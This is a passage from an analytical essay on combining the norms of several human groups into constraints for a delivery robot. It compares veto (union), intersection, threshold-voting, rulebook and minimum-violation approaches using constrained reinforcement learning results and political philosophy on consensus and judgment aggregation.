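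### The argument for a veto

The case for the union rule rests on three premises:

1. Violating a group's norm is worse than forgoing an option.
2. A group that an action would wrong may veto the action.
3. The robot always has an option that nobody vetoes.

If all three are true, the robot should do only what every group permits.

It is plausible that violations are worse than lost options for most deliveries. A late parcel is a small loss, and pushing through a queue of people is rude at best. If the groups are all estimating one norm, the union rule also minimizes expected loss when wrongly permitting an action is sufficiently worse than wrongly forbidding one. But the comparison depends on the cargo. A robot carrying blood to an operating theatre should probably ride in the lift despite B's objection, which a hard limit would not allow. The premise also requires that forgoing an option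 is not itself a violation. At the junction, a robot that forgoes every way forward is waiting in the corridor, which C forbids.

The veto is attractive because it protects people from treatment that others find convenient, but this justification holds only if the objectors are the people the action would wrong. A prohibition set doesn't record whether they are. Suppose B's members never ride in the lift, and the robot shares it only with members of A and C, who don't mind. It is hard to see how this wrongs B. Perhaps B's members simply disapprove of robots in lifts. Or they may have noticed something the others missed, such as a wheelchair user who has to wait because the robot is taking up the space. That would be a good reason to keep the robot out, but the person wronged would be the wheelchair user. To restrict vetoes to those an action would wrong, a designer needs to know who is affected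 in each state, which the methods for learning constraints from demonstrations don't provide.

### When the groups forbid every action

The premise that a safe option always remains is the weakest of the three. It fails at the junction, where B requires waiting by forbidding everything else and C forbids waiting. Whenever one group requires an action that another forbids, the union rule permits no action. Softer limits, which tolerate violations on some share of trips, help only if B's and C's shares add up to at least 100 percent, because every action at the junction breaks B's norm or C's.

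A deadlock can also arise without such a direct clash. Suppose one group permits only the lift and waiting, another only waiting and the courtyard, and a third only the courtyard and the lift. No action is permitted by all three groups, but any two share one, so a designer who compared the groups only in pairs would miss the deadlock.

Standard training may not reveal the deadlock. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) proves, for a problem with one constraint, that if no policy can satisfy it, the largest possible penalty is infinite for every policy. The multipliers can therefore grow without end. Each round of Kim and colleagues' training procedure raises a multiplier in proportion to the policy's excess over the limit. If each group at the junction has such a multiplier and a limit of zero, the robot first crosses the courtyard, until the multipliers for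 A and B make that unattractive. Eventually it switches back and forth between the lift and waiting, because each lift ride raises B's multiplier and each wait raises C's. The procedure returns a random mixture of the policies from all rounds, so after long training the robot takes the lift on about half its trips and waits on the rest. A designer who saw only this result might mistake it for a deliberate compromise.

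The opposite mistake is also possible, since an agent can get stuck even when some policy would satisfy every limit. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots with limits on collisions or boundary crossings, on high speed and on low speed. The two speed limits are compatible, but they can push a policy in opposite directions during training. One simulated car earned reward by following a circular path. Standard training with all constraints weighted equally gave it an average reward of 148 without the low-speed limit. With that limit, the average reward was 22, and violations of the worst-violated constraint reached almost three times the allowed level.

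At each training step, their own method drops constraints that conflict with or duplicate one it has already selected, then follows one of the rest at random. With all three limits in force, it earned a reward of 197, and the worst cost averaged 72 percent of its limit. The figures are averages over four learning algorithms with five random seeds each. Duplicate constraints also hindered standard training. On a task where a car had to reach goals with limits only on collisions and high speed, standard training earned a reward of 0.18 and their method earned 30.57, both at costs slightly above the limit. Groups with similar norms, such as A and B, could hinder a learner in the same way even if they never disagree.

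So a robot that stands still is not proof that the groups' norms conflict. The designer can check by setting the reward aside and finding the policy whose worst excess over any limit is smallest:

$$\min_{\pi,\,t}\; t \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_i(\pi) - \epsilon_i \le t \;\text{ for every } i$$

This is a standard reformulation from optimization. In a small environment with a known model, it becomes a linear program in the occupancy measure, which ordinary software solves exactly. If the smallest $t$ is above zero, no policy meets all the limits. At the junction, with the limits set to zero, the smallest $t$ is 0.5.

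### What happens as groups join

Adding a group can only enlarge the union of the prohibition sets:

$$F_1 \cup \dots \cup F_n \;\subseteq\; F_1 \cup \dots \cup F_n \cup F_{n+1}$$

Adding a group can't restore an action that another group has forbidden, so the best achievable reward can only stay the same or fall. Suppose again that gaps in the records count as prohibitions and that each group independently has a 20 percent chance of a gap for each harmless action. A robot with four harmless actions has at least one still permitted 94 percent of the time with three groups, 37 percent with ten, and about 5 percent with twenty.

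A single group with very sparse records or extreme views can immobilize the robot. The rule also rewards exaggeration once people know about it. A group that wants the robot to wait can declare every alternative forbidden, and the robot will wait unless another group forbids waiting.

### A fallback action

Self-driving cars run into such deadlocks on ordinary roads. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) describes a broken-down vehicle that blocks a lane. A car that is never allowed to cross the lane boundary cannot get past.

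The easiest way to handle deadlocks is to name one action that no group may veto, such as stopping or calling for help. The planner in *Safe and Robust Robot Behavior Planning via Constraint Programming* (2023) notifies the user of any state for which it finds no instructions that would restore safety. This works well if deadlocks are rare and someone answers quickly.

A fallback still overrides some group's objection. If the robot's fallback is to wait, it overrides C's objection to waiting, the only action that C alone forbids. Calling for help usually means waiting until help comes, so it raises the same problem. The union rule also forbids more as groups join, so the robot can end up spending most of its time on a fallback meant for emergencies. The designer should therefore choose the fallback as carefully as any other part of the policy and consider the groups that object to it.

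### Ranked rules

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a different approach, which was used on nuTonomy's self-driving cars. A rule is a function that measures how badly a course of events violates some requirement, with zero for full compliance. A rulebook is a set of such rules with an order of priority, which may leave some pairs of rules unranked. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, there is a higher-ranked rule it violates less. The scheme has no concept of infeasibility, because a car facing only bad outcomes still has to choose the least bad one.

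A rulebook can be applied at the junction by treating each group's prohibitions as one rule. The lift then beats the courtyard and the queue under every ranking, because each of them breaks every rule the lift breaks, and A's as well. The choice between the lift and waiting depends only on how B and C are ranked. The robot waits if B ranks higher and takes the lift if C does. If the designer leaves B and C unranked, the rulebook does not decide between the two options. Censi and colleagues welcome such gaps because they leave engineers free to decide details. Halder and colleagues point out that somebody then has to select a solution, which at the junction means deciding the question the groups disagree about.

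Ranking rules strictly means that no improvement on a lower rule can make up for even the slightest loss on a higher one. In one experiment by Censi and colleagues, a car was traveling at 9.5 meters per second when two vehicles were made to appear to its planner about 12 meters ahead, too close to stop. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to brake and so a lower expected speed at impact. When collisions that would be its fault ranked above those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving against the traffic, which avoided fault but meant a higher expected speed at impact.

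Low-ranked groups may also end up with no influence. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that each level of a strict hierarchy severely restricts the policies left for the next, so the approach does not scale to many conflicting objectives. If violations are measured finely, exact ties on the top rules are rare, so the lower rules seldom matter. Halder and colleagues' planner sorts violations into discrete levels, which produces more ties, and then combines the levels into one number. With three rules and levels from 0 to 7, the score could be $64v_1 + 8v_2 + v_3$, so that a one-level difference on the first rule outweighs any differences on the other two.

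Censi and colleagues prove that adding a rule that ranks below all the others preserves every existing strict preference, and warn that adding one anywhere else may not. Unlike under the union rule, a new group added at the bottom can only decide cases that the existing groups leave open. This keeps a newcomer from immobilizing the robot, but it makes a group's influence depend on when it arrived.

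Ranking rules by subject instead of by group may be fairer, so that everyone's safety comes before everyone's convenience. Censi and colleagues do this for driving rules. Their production system had about 15 rules, and they estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen ranked sets. They put human safety at the top and considered almost all other priorities open to debate. They think regulators, not engineers, should settle the priorities that concern safety and liability, after public discussion.

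### Violating as little as possible

A planner can also add up violations and choose the course with the smallest total. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013) computes a "level of unsafety" for each run from a prioritized set of safety rules. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) explains that planners use such methods because a system generally cannot satisfy all its rules under all conditions. It combines ranked levels with a weight for each rule.

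If the planner uses reward only to break ties, minimum-violation planning agrees with the union rule except in a deadlock, where every course of action violates some constraint. At the junction, if the weights are equal, taking the lift and waiting tie for the fewest violations, and the robot takes the lift because it is faster. B's members may find it hard to accept that a difference in speed overrode their veto. Unequal weights would avoid the tie, but Halder and colleagues report that suitable weights vary greatly between situations and that people easily misinterpret them.

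A variant that seems milder relaxes the limits themselves. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) uses this approach for forecasting models, penalizing each relaxation and loosening the limits until the marginal gain in the objective equals the marginal penalty. Let $\zeta_i$ be the share of trips on which the robot breaks group $i$'s norm, and let it maximize its average reward minus $5(\zeta_A^2 + \zeta_B^2 + \zeta_C^2)$. It then crosses the courtyard on 20 percent of trips, takes the lift on 35 percent and waits on 45 percent. The deadlock is between B and C, so the robot could respect A's norm on every trip, but it sometimes breaks that norm because crossing the courtyard earns a high reward. Trading violations against reward leads the robot to commit avoidable violations too, so a designer who wants to keep as much of the veto as possible should minimize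 violations first, then maximize reward.

### Vetoes for grave matters only

The last repair keeps the veto but applies it to fewer actions. The designer splits each prohibition set into grave prohibitions $G_i$ and the rest, forbids everything in $G_1 \cup \dots \cup G_n$, and leaves the remaining actions to a less demanding rule. Suppose the only grave prohibition is on cutting through the queue, because the robot could knock someone over. The veto then removes only that option. A two-of-three vote on the others excludes the courtyard, so the robot takes the lift.

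A drone experiment in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) illustrates the benefit of such a split. The drones had to pass through a tunnel one at a time. They had hard constraints against hitting the wall or coming too close to each other, as well as a soft constraint. The method temporarily broke the soft constraint to let one drone through. According to the paper, the two standard methods used for comparison, which rely only on learned multipliers, cannot give one constraint priority over another.

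In the drone experiment, the researchers decided which constraints were hard. Groups of people would have to agree on which prohibitions are serious, and their demonstrations are little help. One person may never cut through a queue and another may never walk on gravel, but their behavior doesn't show how serious each considers the violation. If the designer asks them instead, each group has a reason to call all its prohibitions serious, which would bring back the full union rule. An outside standard, such as a risk of injury, limits this temptation but overrules groups whose most serious objections have nothing to do with injury.

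Vetoes over serious harms can still conflict. If B considers every moving robot a danger to frail residents and C considers a blocked corridor a fire hazard, both objections concern injury, and the robot again has no permitted action. The designer then also needs a ranking or a fallback.

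## The intersection rule: forbidding only what every group forbids

The intersection rule forbids an action only if every group forbids it, whereas under the union rule one group's prohibition is enough. At the junction, the only prohibition that every group shares is the ban on cutting through the queue.

The rule "forbid only what every group forbids" is clear for a single decision, but it can mean two different things when the robot takes several steps in a row.

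### Step by step or policy by policy

The step-by-step version checks each action in each state on its own. The robot may take action $a$ in state $s$ if at least one group permits it there:

$$(s,a) \in P_1 \cup \dots \cup P_n$$

The policy-by-policy version checks everything the robot does against one group at a time. Let $\Pi_i$ be the set of policies that satisfy group $i$'s constraints in full. The robot's policy must then satisfy

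$$\pi \in \Pi_1 \cup \dots \cup \Pi_n, \qquad \Pi_i = \{\pi : J_i(\pi) \le \epsilon_i\}$$

In the step-by-step version, at least one group must permit each step, but it can be a different group each time. In the policy-by-policy version, the same group must permit every step. If the limits are hard, any policy that passes the policy-by-policy version also passes the step-by-step version, but the reverse is not always true.

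The step-by-step version is easy to compute. It sets the occupancy measure to zero wherever all groups object, so the allowed set is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two allowed occupancy measures is also allowed. *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2024) assumes convexity and notes that existing solvers can handle several problems of this kind.

The policy-by-policy version generally lacks this property. All three groups forbid the queue, so the robot's remaining options at the junction can be drawn as a triangle with the courtyard, the lift and waiting at its corners. Every other point is a mixture of the three. A accepts the side between the lift and waiting, and C accepts the side between the courtyard and the lift. B accepts only the waiting corner, which is already on A's side. The allowed set is therefore these two sides of the triangle.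 The robot may cross the courtyard on every trip or wait on every trip, but it may not do each half the time. The union of the groups' sets is convex only in special cases, such as when one group's set contains all the others, as A's contains B's.

Choosing between groups at random before each trip doesn't help. *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (2019) calls this a mixed policy, in which the agent draws one policy at the start of an episode and follows it until the end. Each trip would then satisfy one group completely, but over many trips a coin flip between B's policy and C's produces the same half-and-half mixture that neither group accepts.

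If only B and C were involved, the allowed set would split into two separate pieces, the waiting corner and the side opposite it. *Situational-Constrained Sequential Resources Allocation via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses the same problem for constraints of the form "either this or that", and explains that training methods that improve a policy by small steps fail when the allowed regions are disconnected. A common workaround is to penalize only the alternative that the policy violates least, but the paper warns that training can then fix on an alternative that no policy can satisfy. Suppose the robot exceeds one group's limit by 0.1 and can never do better, while it exceeds another's by 0.5 but could meet that limit with practice. If only the smaller excess is penalized, the robot keeps working on the limit it can't meet. The paper instead selects the alternative at random, with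 set probabilities.

A designer with only a few groups can avoid all this by solving one ordinary problem per group and keeping the best result:

$$\max_{\pi \,\in\, \Pi_1 \cup \dots \cup \Pi_n} J_r(\pi) \;=\; \max_{i}\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi_i} J_r(\pi)$$

As the equation shows, under the policy-by-policy version the robot follows all of one group's rules and disregards the other groups' rules. It follows the group whose rules allow the highest reward. At the junction, the best rewards are 2 under A's rules, 1 under B's and 4 under C's, so the robot follows C's rules in the building, regardless of how many people belong to C or how good their reasons are.

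### A trip that every group condemns

The step-by-step version avoids favoring one group, but it has a worse fault. Suppose the robot has a delivery upstairs, so the courtyard route is no use. It shares the lift, which only B forbids, and then waits in the corridor until the way is clear, which only C forbids. The rule allows both steps because two groups permit each one. But B and C each object to one of the steps, so two of the three groups think the robot did something it should never do. A objects to neither step, so the policy-by-policy version also allows the trip.

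Now add a step that only A forbids. The corridor ends at a reading room, which A's members keep free of traffic and the others walk through. The robot cuts through it as well:

| Step | Group A | Group B | Group C | Step-by-step version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share the lift | permits | forbids | permits | permits |
| Wait in the corridor | permits | permits | forbids | permits |
| Cut through the reading room | forbids | permits | permits | permits |
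| The whole trip | condemns | condemns | condemns | permits |

All three groups condemn a trip that the rule allows at every step. A two-of-three vote on each step would also allow it, since no more than one group objects to any step. Only the policy-by-policy version of the rule forbids the trip.

The robot relied on different groups' permission at different steps, even though no group was unreasonable and the learning method made no mistake. Longer trips give it more chances to do this. Suppose three groups each forbid a random 20 percent of possible steps, independently of one another. A random ten-step trip passes the step-by-step version 92 percent of the time, but only 29 percent of such trips satisfy at least one group throughout. So 63 percent of trips pass at every step but break every group's norms somewhere.

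Under the intersection rule, a group's prohibition takes effect only when all the others already agree with it, so nobody gives way to an objector. Each group here objects to one step out of three, and one could defend the result as the ordinary compromise of living together. That defense would be convincing if the groups were trading, so that A put up with the reading room because B and C gave way on something A cared about, but A gets only a faster robot in return.

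### Why require everyone's agreement?

One political argument for the rule is that a prohibition limits everyone and so needs everyone's agreement. Political philosophers discuss a similar requirement, called public justification, that common rules be acceptable to everyone they bind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* distinguishes theorists who want everyone to accept a rule for shared reasons from those who allow each point of view its own reasons. The intersection rule resembles the second position because it requires only that the groups forbid the same things. But even that position requires each group to have good reasons, and a record of what people avoid does not include their reasons.

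The argument works better for laws than for robots, because a law takes away some of people's freedom to act as they choose. Banning the robot from the lift doesn't restrict the people in the lift. It slows the robot down, which inconveniences its owner and whoever is waiting for the parcel. If unanimity is supposed to protect people from having things imposed on them, it could equally mean that the robot needs everyone's agreement before it gets in, which is the union rule. So the argument depends on whether the prohibition or the robot's action is the imposition. Requiring unanimity to forbid makes sense for a rule that restricts what residents themselves may do in the courtyard, but mostly not for one that restricts a machine moving among them.

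Another argument for the rule is that if the groups are all trying to follow one norm, a prohibition that every group observes is the surest sign of what that norm is. Suppose each group is right 80 percent of the time, independently. Three groups will all wrongly forbid a harmless action only 0.8 percent of the time, but they will all correctly forbid a truly prohibited one only 51 percent of the time. With ten groups, that second figure falls to 11 percent, so the rule would miss most real prohibitions. In the courtyard case, two groups object and the odds of a real prohibition are four to one, so permitting the crossing minimizes expected loss only if a wrongful ban is more than four times as bad as a wrongful crossing. That could be true for urgent medicine but hardly for ordinary parcels.

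Shared avoidance can also have causes other than a norm. Shah and colleagues describe the constraints that all drivers share as both physical and legal. Everyone drives around concrete barriers and stops at red lights, but only stopping at red lights reflects what people think drivers owe one another. It does little harm if the robot treats both as off limits, but the shared set may look like a substantial moral agreement when much of it consists of physical obstacles.

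The argument that the robot always has something to do is the strongest of the three. If even one group permits at least one action in each state, the robot always has an action available. The policy-by-policy version likewise has a solution as long as one group's constraints are feasible. This is an advantage over the union rule, which leaves the robot with no permitted action at the junction. But the intersection rule only guarantees an action that at least one group permits, and every action in the trip through the reading room met that condition.

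### Protections that only one group needs

Suppose a fourth group joins, whose members use wheelchairs and never leave anything on the ramp by the entrance. The other three groups use the stairs and often park trolleys on the ramp. Under the intersection rule, the robot may park there too, because those three groups' records show that they permit it.

The people who depend on a protection often insist on it, while everyone else has little reason to notice it. The intersection rule keeps only the prohibitions that every group shares, so it systematically drops those that protect one group from the habits of the rest.

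The problem affects even the gravest prohibitions. Taylor (1996), in *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights*, remarks that taking human life is wrong everywhere, at least in certain circumstances and for certain categories of persons. That qualification can leave the intersection empty. Suppose, as an extreme case, that three groups each forbid harming their own members and permit harming outsiders. If the state records whom the robot is about to harm, only the victim's own group forbids the harm, so the rule protects nobody. If the designer had recorded the action simply as "harming a person", all three groups would have forbidden it, so the result depends on how finely the designer describes the action.

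One permissive group can also cancel any prohibition. If one group forbids nothing, the intersection is empty, whatever the others forbid. The policy-by-policy version has the same problem, because a group without constraints accepts every policy. A company that wants its robots to move faster would only need to get one such group onto the list. The intersection rule therefore creates an incentive to recruit groups with no objections, whereas the union rule encourages groups to exaggerate their objections.

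Bad data can also make the intersection rule too permissive. Suppose every group forbids cutting through the queue, but each has an independent 5 percent chance that its records include a lapse that the learning method mistakes for permission. With ten groups, the rule keeps the prohibition 60 percent of the time, and with fifty, only 8 percent. Pooling everyone's demonstrations has the same weakness because it is an implicit intersection.

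The designer could exclude groups whose permissions seem outrageous. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, asks whether any system that learns values from behavior should include data from people who are manifestly unethical or unreasonable. Excluding them is sensible in clear cases, but the designer is then using the exclusions to settle moral questions that the rule was supposed to settle.

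### Is a small shared core enough?

Defenders of the intersection rule can accept that it forbids little and argue that this is enough. They can say that people disagree about courtyards and lifts but agree on the things that matter most, and that a machine that serves everybody should enforce only those. In *Justice and Communitarian Identity Politics*, Kelly (2018) finds a version of this idea in the work of the philosopher Michael Walzer, who treats minimum international standards as an overlap between conceptions of justice that each rest on a local consensus. *Positive Alignment* (2026) suggests that organizations could anchor AI systems to values that recur across many cultures, such as bodily and psychological safety and the ability to form relationships, but warns against assuming a global consensus.

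Every group may share only a few prohibitions. Cohen argues in *Minimalism About Human Rights* that the world's ethical traditions, taken as they stand, can hardly be expected to share more than prohibitions on violating bodily security. *Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political*, by a critic of Rawls, goes further and argues that the political matters free of reasonable disagreement are few and highly abstract. According to Gabriel, rights not to be harmed have wide support but rule out only one class of actions, while rights to goods and services would give designers more guidance but have much less support.

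A core limited to bodily security would still be worth enforcing, because it would keep the robot from pushing through the queue. But it would not constrain the robot where the groups disagree, so the robot would do whatever its reward favored there. At the junction, it would take the courtyard, the option that two groups forbid.

Groups can also agree on the wording of a principle but disagree about what it means. Gabriel cites a content analysis of 84 AI ethics documents that found convergence on five principles, including transparency, fairness and privacy. But the documents differed substantively over what the principles mean, whom they concern and how to put them into practice. Companies had written the largest share of the documents, and several regions were underrepresented. Gabriel concludes that talk of a consensus may be premature. Three groups could all forbid "blocking the corridor"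 and disagree about whether a robot that waits there for thirty seconds is blocking it. Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, calls agreement on principles worthless unless people also agree on how to gather and assess the evidence for applying them. Learning from behavior partly avoids this problem, because it records what people do in particular states and not the words they use. But the problem with descriptions returns as soon as the robot has to generalize to a state that nobody has demonstrated.

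People often cite Rawls's overlapping consensus in support of a shared core, but it requires considerably more than the intersection rule does. In Rawls's model case, a religious believer, a liberal in the tradition of Kant or Mill, and someone with no complete moral doctrine all affirm the same principles of political justice, each for their own moral reasons. Taylor describes the same hope for human rights, that people would agree on norms of conduct while disagreeing on why those norms are right. A mere coincidence of rules is not an overlapping consensus. Rawls calls it a modus vivendi, like a treaty that two hostile states keep only while it suits both.

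Rawls's test is whether support survives a change in power. Sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants fail it because both held that a ruler should suppress heresy, so either would have abandoned toleration once dominant. During a truce, they might have behaved just like people who believed in toleration.

Prohibition sets also fail to distinguish between different reasons for avoiding an action. Suppose A's members never cut through the queue because they think it is wrong, and C's members never do because a guard is watching. Neither group's records show anyone cutting through, so the intersection forbids it. If the guard leaves, C's members start cutting through, and the designer retrains the robot on new records, the prohibition disappears. The designer could apply something like Rawls's test beforehand by checking whether C's members respect queues in parts of the building where they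 are in the majority and nobody supervises them.

Groups whose rules happen to coincide can develop a firmer agreement over time. Rawls suggests that people may first accept a principle of toleration reluctantly, as the only alternative to endless conflict, then come to value what it achieves, and finally revise their wider beliefs where these clash with it. This takes generations, so the designers of a robot trained on this year's records can't assume that it has happened.

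Cohen objects to the search for existing overlap itself. Each tradition contains rival interpretations, so there is no fixed set of norms to intersect. Group B may well include people who ride the lift and others who think nobody should. Cohen proposes to work out a reasonable common standard independently and let each tradition find grounds for it within its own beliefs. The Catholic Church, for example, once taught that error has no rights, but at the Second Vatican Council it reinterpreted human dignity and came to support religious freedom on principle. An intersection of doctrines taken a few decades earlier would probably have left religious freedom out.

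Cohen also gives reasons people might accept a common standard that requires less than they believe is right. One is toleration, since people can think an arrangement unjust and still recognize that reasonable people disagree about it. A's members may believe that crossing the courtyard is wrong and also that a shared robot need not follow A's rule. The designer can tell from their record only that they don't cross, and would have to ask them which of their prohibitions they would impose on others. Cohen thinks that reasons like toleration lead to a shorter list than full justice would require, but a longer one than bodily security alone.

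For the delivery robot, this approach would mean drafting a short list of prohibitions and asking each group whether it could accept them. The list might include a ban on blocking the ramp, even though only the wheelchair users' records support such a ban. The stair users have parked trolleys on the ramp for years, but they may accept the ban once someone explains what the ramp is for.

The designer should keep a record of the prohibitions left off the final list. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) draws on several traditions in political philosophy for the principle that genuine conflicts of value should stay visible in deliberation. The intersection rule's output hides these conflicts, because an action that two groups forbid looks the same as one that no group forbids. With this record, the robot could at least choose the less contested of two equally fast routes,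 and B's members could learn that someone had noticed their objection to the lift.

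## Threshold voting on prohibitions

A designer can also set the threshold $q$ between one objection (the union rule) and objections from every group (the intersection rule). With three groups, the only value in between is two, and under that rule the robot at the junction takes the lift. With ten groups, there are eight values in between, and a majority requires at least six objections.

Judgment aggregation, the theory of combining several people's yes-or-no judgments, calls these procedures quota rules. Dietrich and List (2007), in *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules*, define a quota rule as one that accepts a proposition if at least a set number of people accept it. The number may differ from one proposition to another. They prove that only quota rules meet all of the following conditions:

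- The rule works for every possible combination of rational judgments.
- It treats all people alike.
- It neither always accepts nor always rejects any proposition.
- Its verdict on a proposition depends only on the votes on that proposition.
- Extra support never turns acceptance into rejection.

A designer who wants a different kind of rule has to give up one of these properties. For example, a rule that gives some groups more weight doesn't treat groups equally, and a rule that checks whether the robot still has another option doesn't treat each proposition separately.

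### Why a majority?

The best-known argument for a majority threshold is May's 1952 theorem. Miller (2013), in *Community Standards*, summarizes it as showing that anonymity, neutrality and a strong form of responsiveness imply majority rule. Anonymity means that the verdict depends only on how many groups object, not on which ones. Neutrality, in May's sense, means that if every group reversed its vote, the verdict would reverse too. Strong responsiveness means that one changed vote breaks a tie.

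Majority rule is the only threshold rule that satisfies neutrality, which requires the outcome to reverse when every group reverses its vote. Suppose the rule forbids an action when at least $q$ of $n$ groups object. If $k$ groups object at first, $n-k$ object after the reversal, so neutrality requires exactly one of $k$ and $n-k$ to be at least $q$. This holds for every $k$ only if $q = (n+1)/2$. When $n$ is even, this is not a whole number, and a tie is possible. May's theorem allows a tie as an outcome, but the robot either rides in the lift or does not, so the designer has to decide whether a tie forbids or permits the action.

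Neutrality is also the condition a designer has most reason to doubt. It treats wrongly permitting an action and wrongly forbidding one as equally serious, although the first may injure somebody and the second may only delay a parcel. Dietrich and List point out that many real decision-making bodies require more votes for weightier decisions, such as constitutional amendments. May's theorem supports majority rule if the designer knows nothing about the stakes, but designers of robots that work in corridors usually know something about them.

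Threshold voting is harder when some groups have shown no view on an action. Suppose three of ten groups forbid an action, one permits it, and six have never had the chance to show a view. If a prohibition needs six votes, the action is permitted, because silence counts as permission. If it needs only a majority of the groups with a view, the action is forbidden. The designer could let the threshold depend on how many groups have a view, but should then require a minimum number of such groups. Otherwise a single group could decide every action on which the others are silent.

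### Votes on connected questions

A threshold rule decides each question separately, so it can give inconsistent answers when the questions are logically connected. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes three judges deciding whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge accepts both points, another accepts only that there was a contract, and the third accepts only that the defendant's conduct would have broken one. A majority therefore accepts each point, but a majority also finds the defendant not liable.

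The same can happen to a robot. Suppose the designer asks three groups about stopping in a side passage, and all of them agree that the robot may stop there exactly when the passage is wide enough and the stop is short enough:

| | Is the passage wide enough? | Is the stop short enough? | May the robot stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | yes | yes | yes |
| Group B | yes | no | no |
| Group C | no | yes | no |
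| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The robot keeps moving if the groups vote on the action, but stops if they vote on the two conditions and the designer draws the conclusion. This difference matters most in places where nobody has given a demonstration, because there the robot can rely only on general conditions such as width.

List and Pettit prove that majority voting is not the only culprit. Their theorem applies whenever the questions include two separate propositions, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim. It assumes that each person's judgments are complete (they answer every question), consistent and deductively closed (they include whatever follows from them). No procedure can then guarantee collective judgments with the same three properties if it meets these conditions:

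- **Universal domain:** it accepts every possible combination of such personal judgments.
- **Anonymity:** it treats people alike.
- **Systematicity:** it treats propositions alike, so that two propositions with the same pattern of votes get the same verdict.

The most practical way out for a robot is probably to give up systematicity by having people vote only on the conditions and deriving the verdict on the action from the results. List and Pettit warn that people may not agree on which propositions should come first. For example, a member of C who is sure that robots must never stop in passages may infer from that belief that the passage is too narrow. Another way out is to leave a question open unless a large majority agrees on the answer. List and Pettit think most groups that did this would end up in "suspended animation", and the robot in the passage has to do something even if the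 question is left open.

Dietrich and List allow a different threshold for each proposition, so they do not require systematicity. Let $m_p$ be the number of votes needed to accept proposition $p$. A minimal inconsistent set $Z$ is a set of propositions that cannot all be true together, although any smaller selection from it can. A quota rule always gives consistent verdicts if and only if

$$\sum_{p \in Z} m_p > n\,(|Z|-1) \quad \text{for every minimal inconsistent set } Z$$

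This is enough because a consistent person accepts at most $|Z|-1$ of the propositions in $Z$, so $n$ people cast at most $n(|Z|-1)$ votes for them. If the thresholds add up to more than that, the propositions cannot all pass.

In the side passage, let $w$, $s$ and $r$ be the votes needed to accept that the passage is wide enough, that the stop is short enough and that the robot may stop. The rule must also accept exactly one answer to each question, so the votes needed for "yes" and for "no" must add up to $n+1$. Together, the inequalities require $r \ge w$, $r \ge s$ and $w + s \ge n + r$, which force all three numbers to equal $n$. Permission to stop then needs every group's agreement, so a single objection forbids it, as under the union rule. If either condition were sufficient by itself, the calculation would reverse, and one group's permission would be enough, as under the intersection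 rule. Dietrich and List reach a similar result in an example about a government deciding whether to act against another country. The only thresholds that work there are one vote for some propositions and unanimity for others, which they call "a questionable aggregation rule".

### When some action is sure to remain

Actions are also connected simply because the robot has to do one of them. The counting argument shows which thresholds always leave it a permitted action. Suppose the robot has $m$ actions available in some state, and each of the $n$ groups permits at least one of them. To forbid all $m$ actions, a threshold rule needs at least $mq$ objections in total. Each group objects to at most $m-1$ actions, so there can be no more than $n(m-1)$. The rule therefore always leaves an action if

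$$q > n\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)$$

No lower threshold gives this guarantee. If each group permits only one action and the groups are spread as evenly as possible across the actions, each action has at most $\lceil n/m \rceil$ supporters. So if $q$ does not satisfy the inequality, every action has at least $q$ objections.

If three groups each permit at least one of three actions, a threshold above 2 guarantees that some action remains permitted. A threshold of 2 does not. Suppose group A permits only taking the lift, B only waiting and C only crossing the courtyard. Each action has two objections, so a majority vote forbids all three. The intersection rule permits all three, because it forbids an action only when all three groups object.

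The table gives the lowest threshold that guarantees a permitted action:

| | 2 actions | 3 actions | 4 actions | 10 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 groups | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 groups | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 10 groups | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| 50 groups | 26 | 34 | 38 | 46 |

For the numbers of groups in the table, a majority is enough only when the robot has two actions, except that with four groups, a majority of three is also enough for three actions. When there are at least as many actions as groups, only the intersection rule gives the guarantee. This will usually be the case for a robot that can choose among dozens of speeds and directions.

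A designer may not need the worst-case guarantee. If three groups each independently forbid a random 20 percent of actions, a majority vote forbids all four actions at a junction about once in 8,500 times, while the union rule does so about once in 18. A majority vote with a sensible fallback may therefore work well for single decisions. It does not ensure that a whole trip is acceptable, however. It allowed every step of the trip through the lift, corridor and reading room, although all three groups condemned the trip as a whole.

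The table gives no guarantee for a majority vote at the original junction, which has four actions and three groups, but the vote still leaves the robot two options. List and Pettit describe a condition that explains why. When the groups are lined up in the order B, A, C, those that forbid any given action stand together at one end, unless all the groups forbid it. If an odd number of groups can be lined up this way, the majority always agrees with the middle group. The two-of-three vote therefore forbids exactly what A forbids, and A permits the lift and waiting. No such order exists when each group permits a single, different action, because the only group that permits an action must stand at an end of the line, and all three groups can't fit at two ends.

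A designer can also set a separate threshold $q_a$ for each action $a$. Dietrich and List's inequality then becomes a budget:

$$\sum_{a} (n - q_a) \le n - 1$$

Each term is the number of steps by which an action's threshold falls below unanimity. With three groups, the designer can lower thresholds by two steps in total. If both steps go to the queue, any one group can forbid it, while forbidding any other action takes all three objections, so the robot crosses the courtyard. If the queue and the courtyard get one step each, any two groups can forbid either, and the robot takes the lift. Both versions always leave the robot at least one permitted action. Vetoes for grave matters are limited, because letting one group forbid a single action uses all the available steps.

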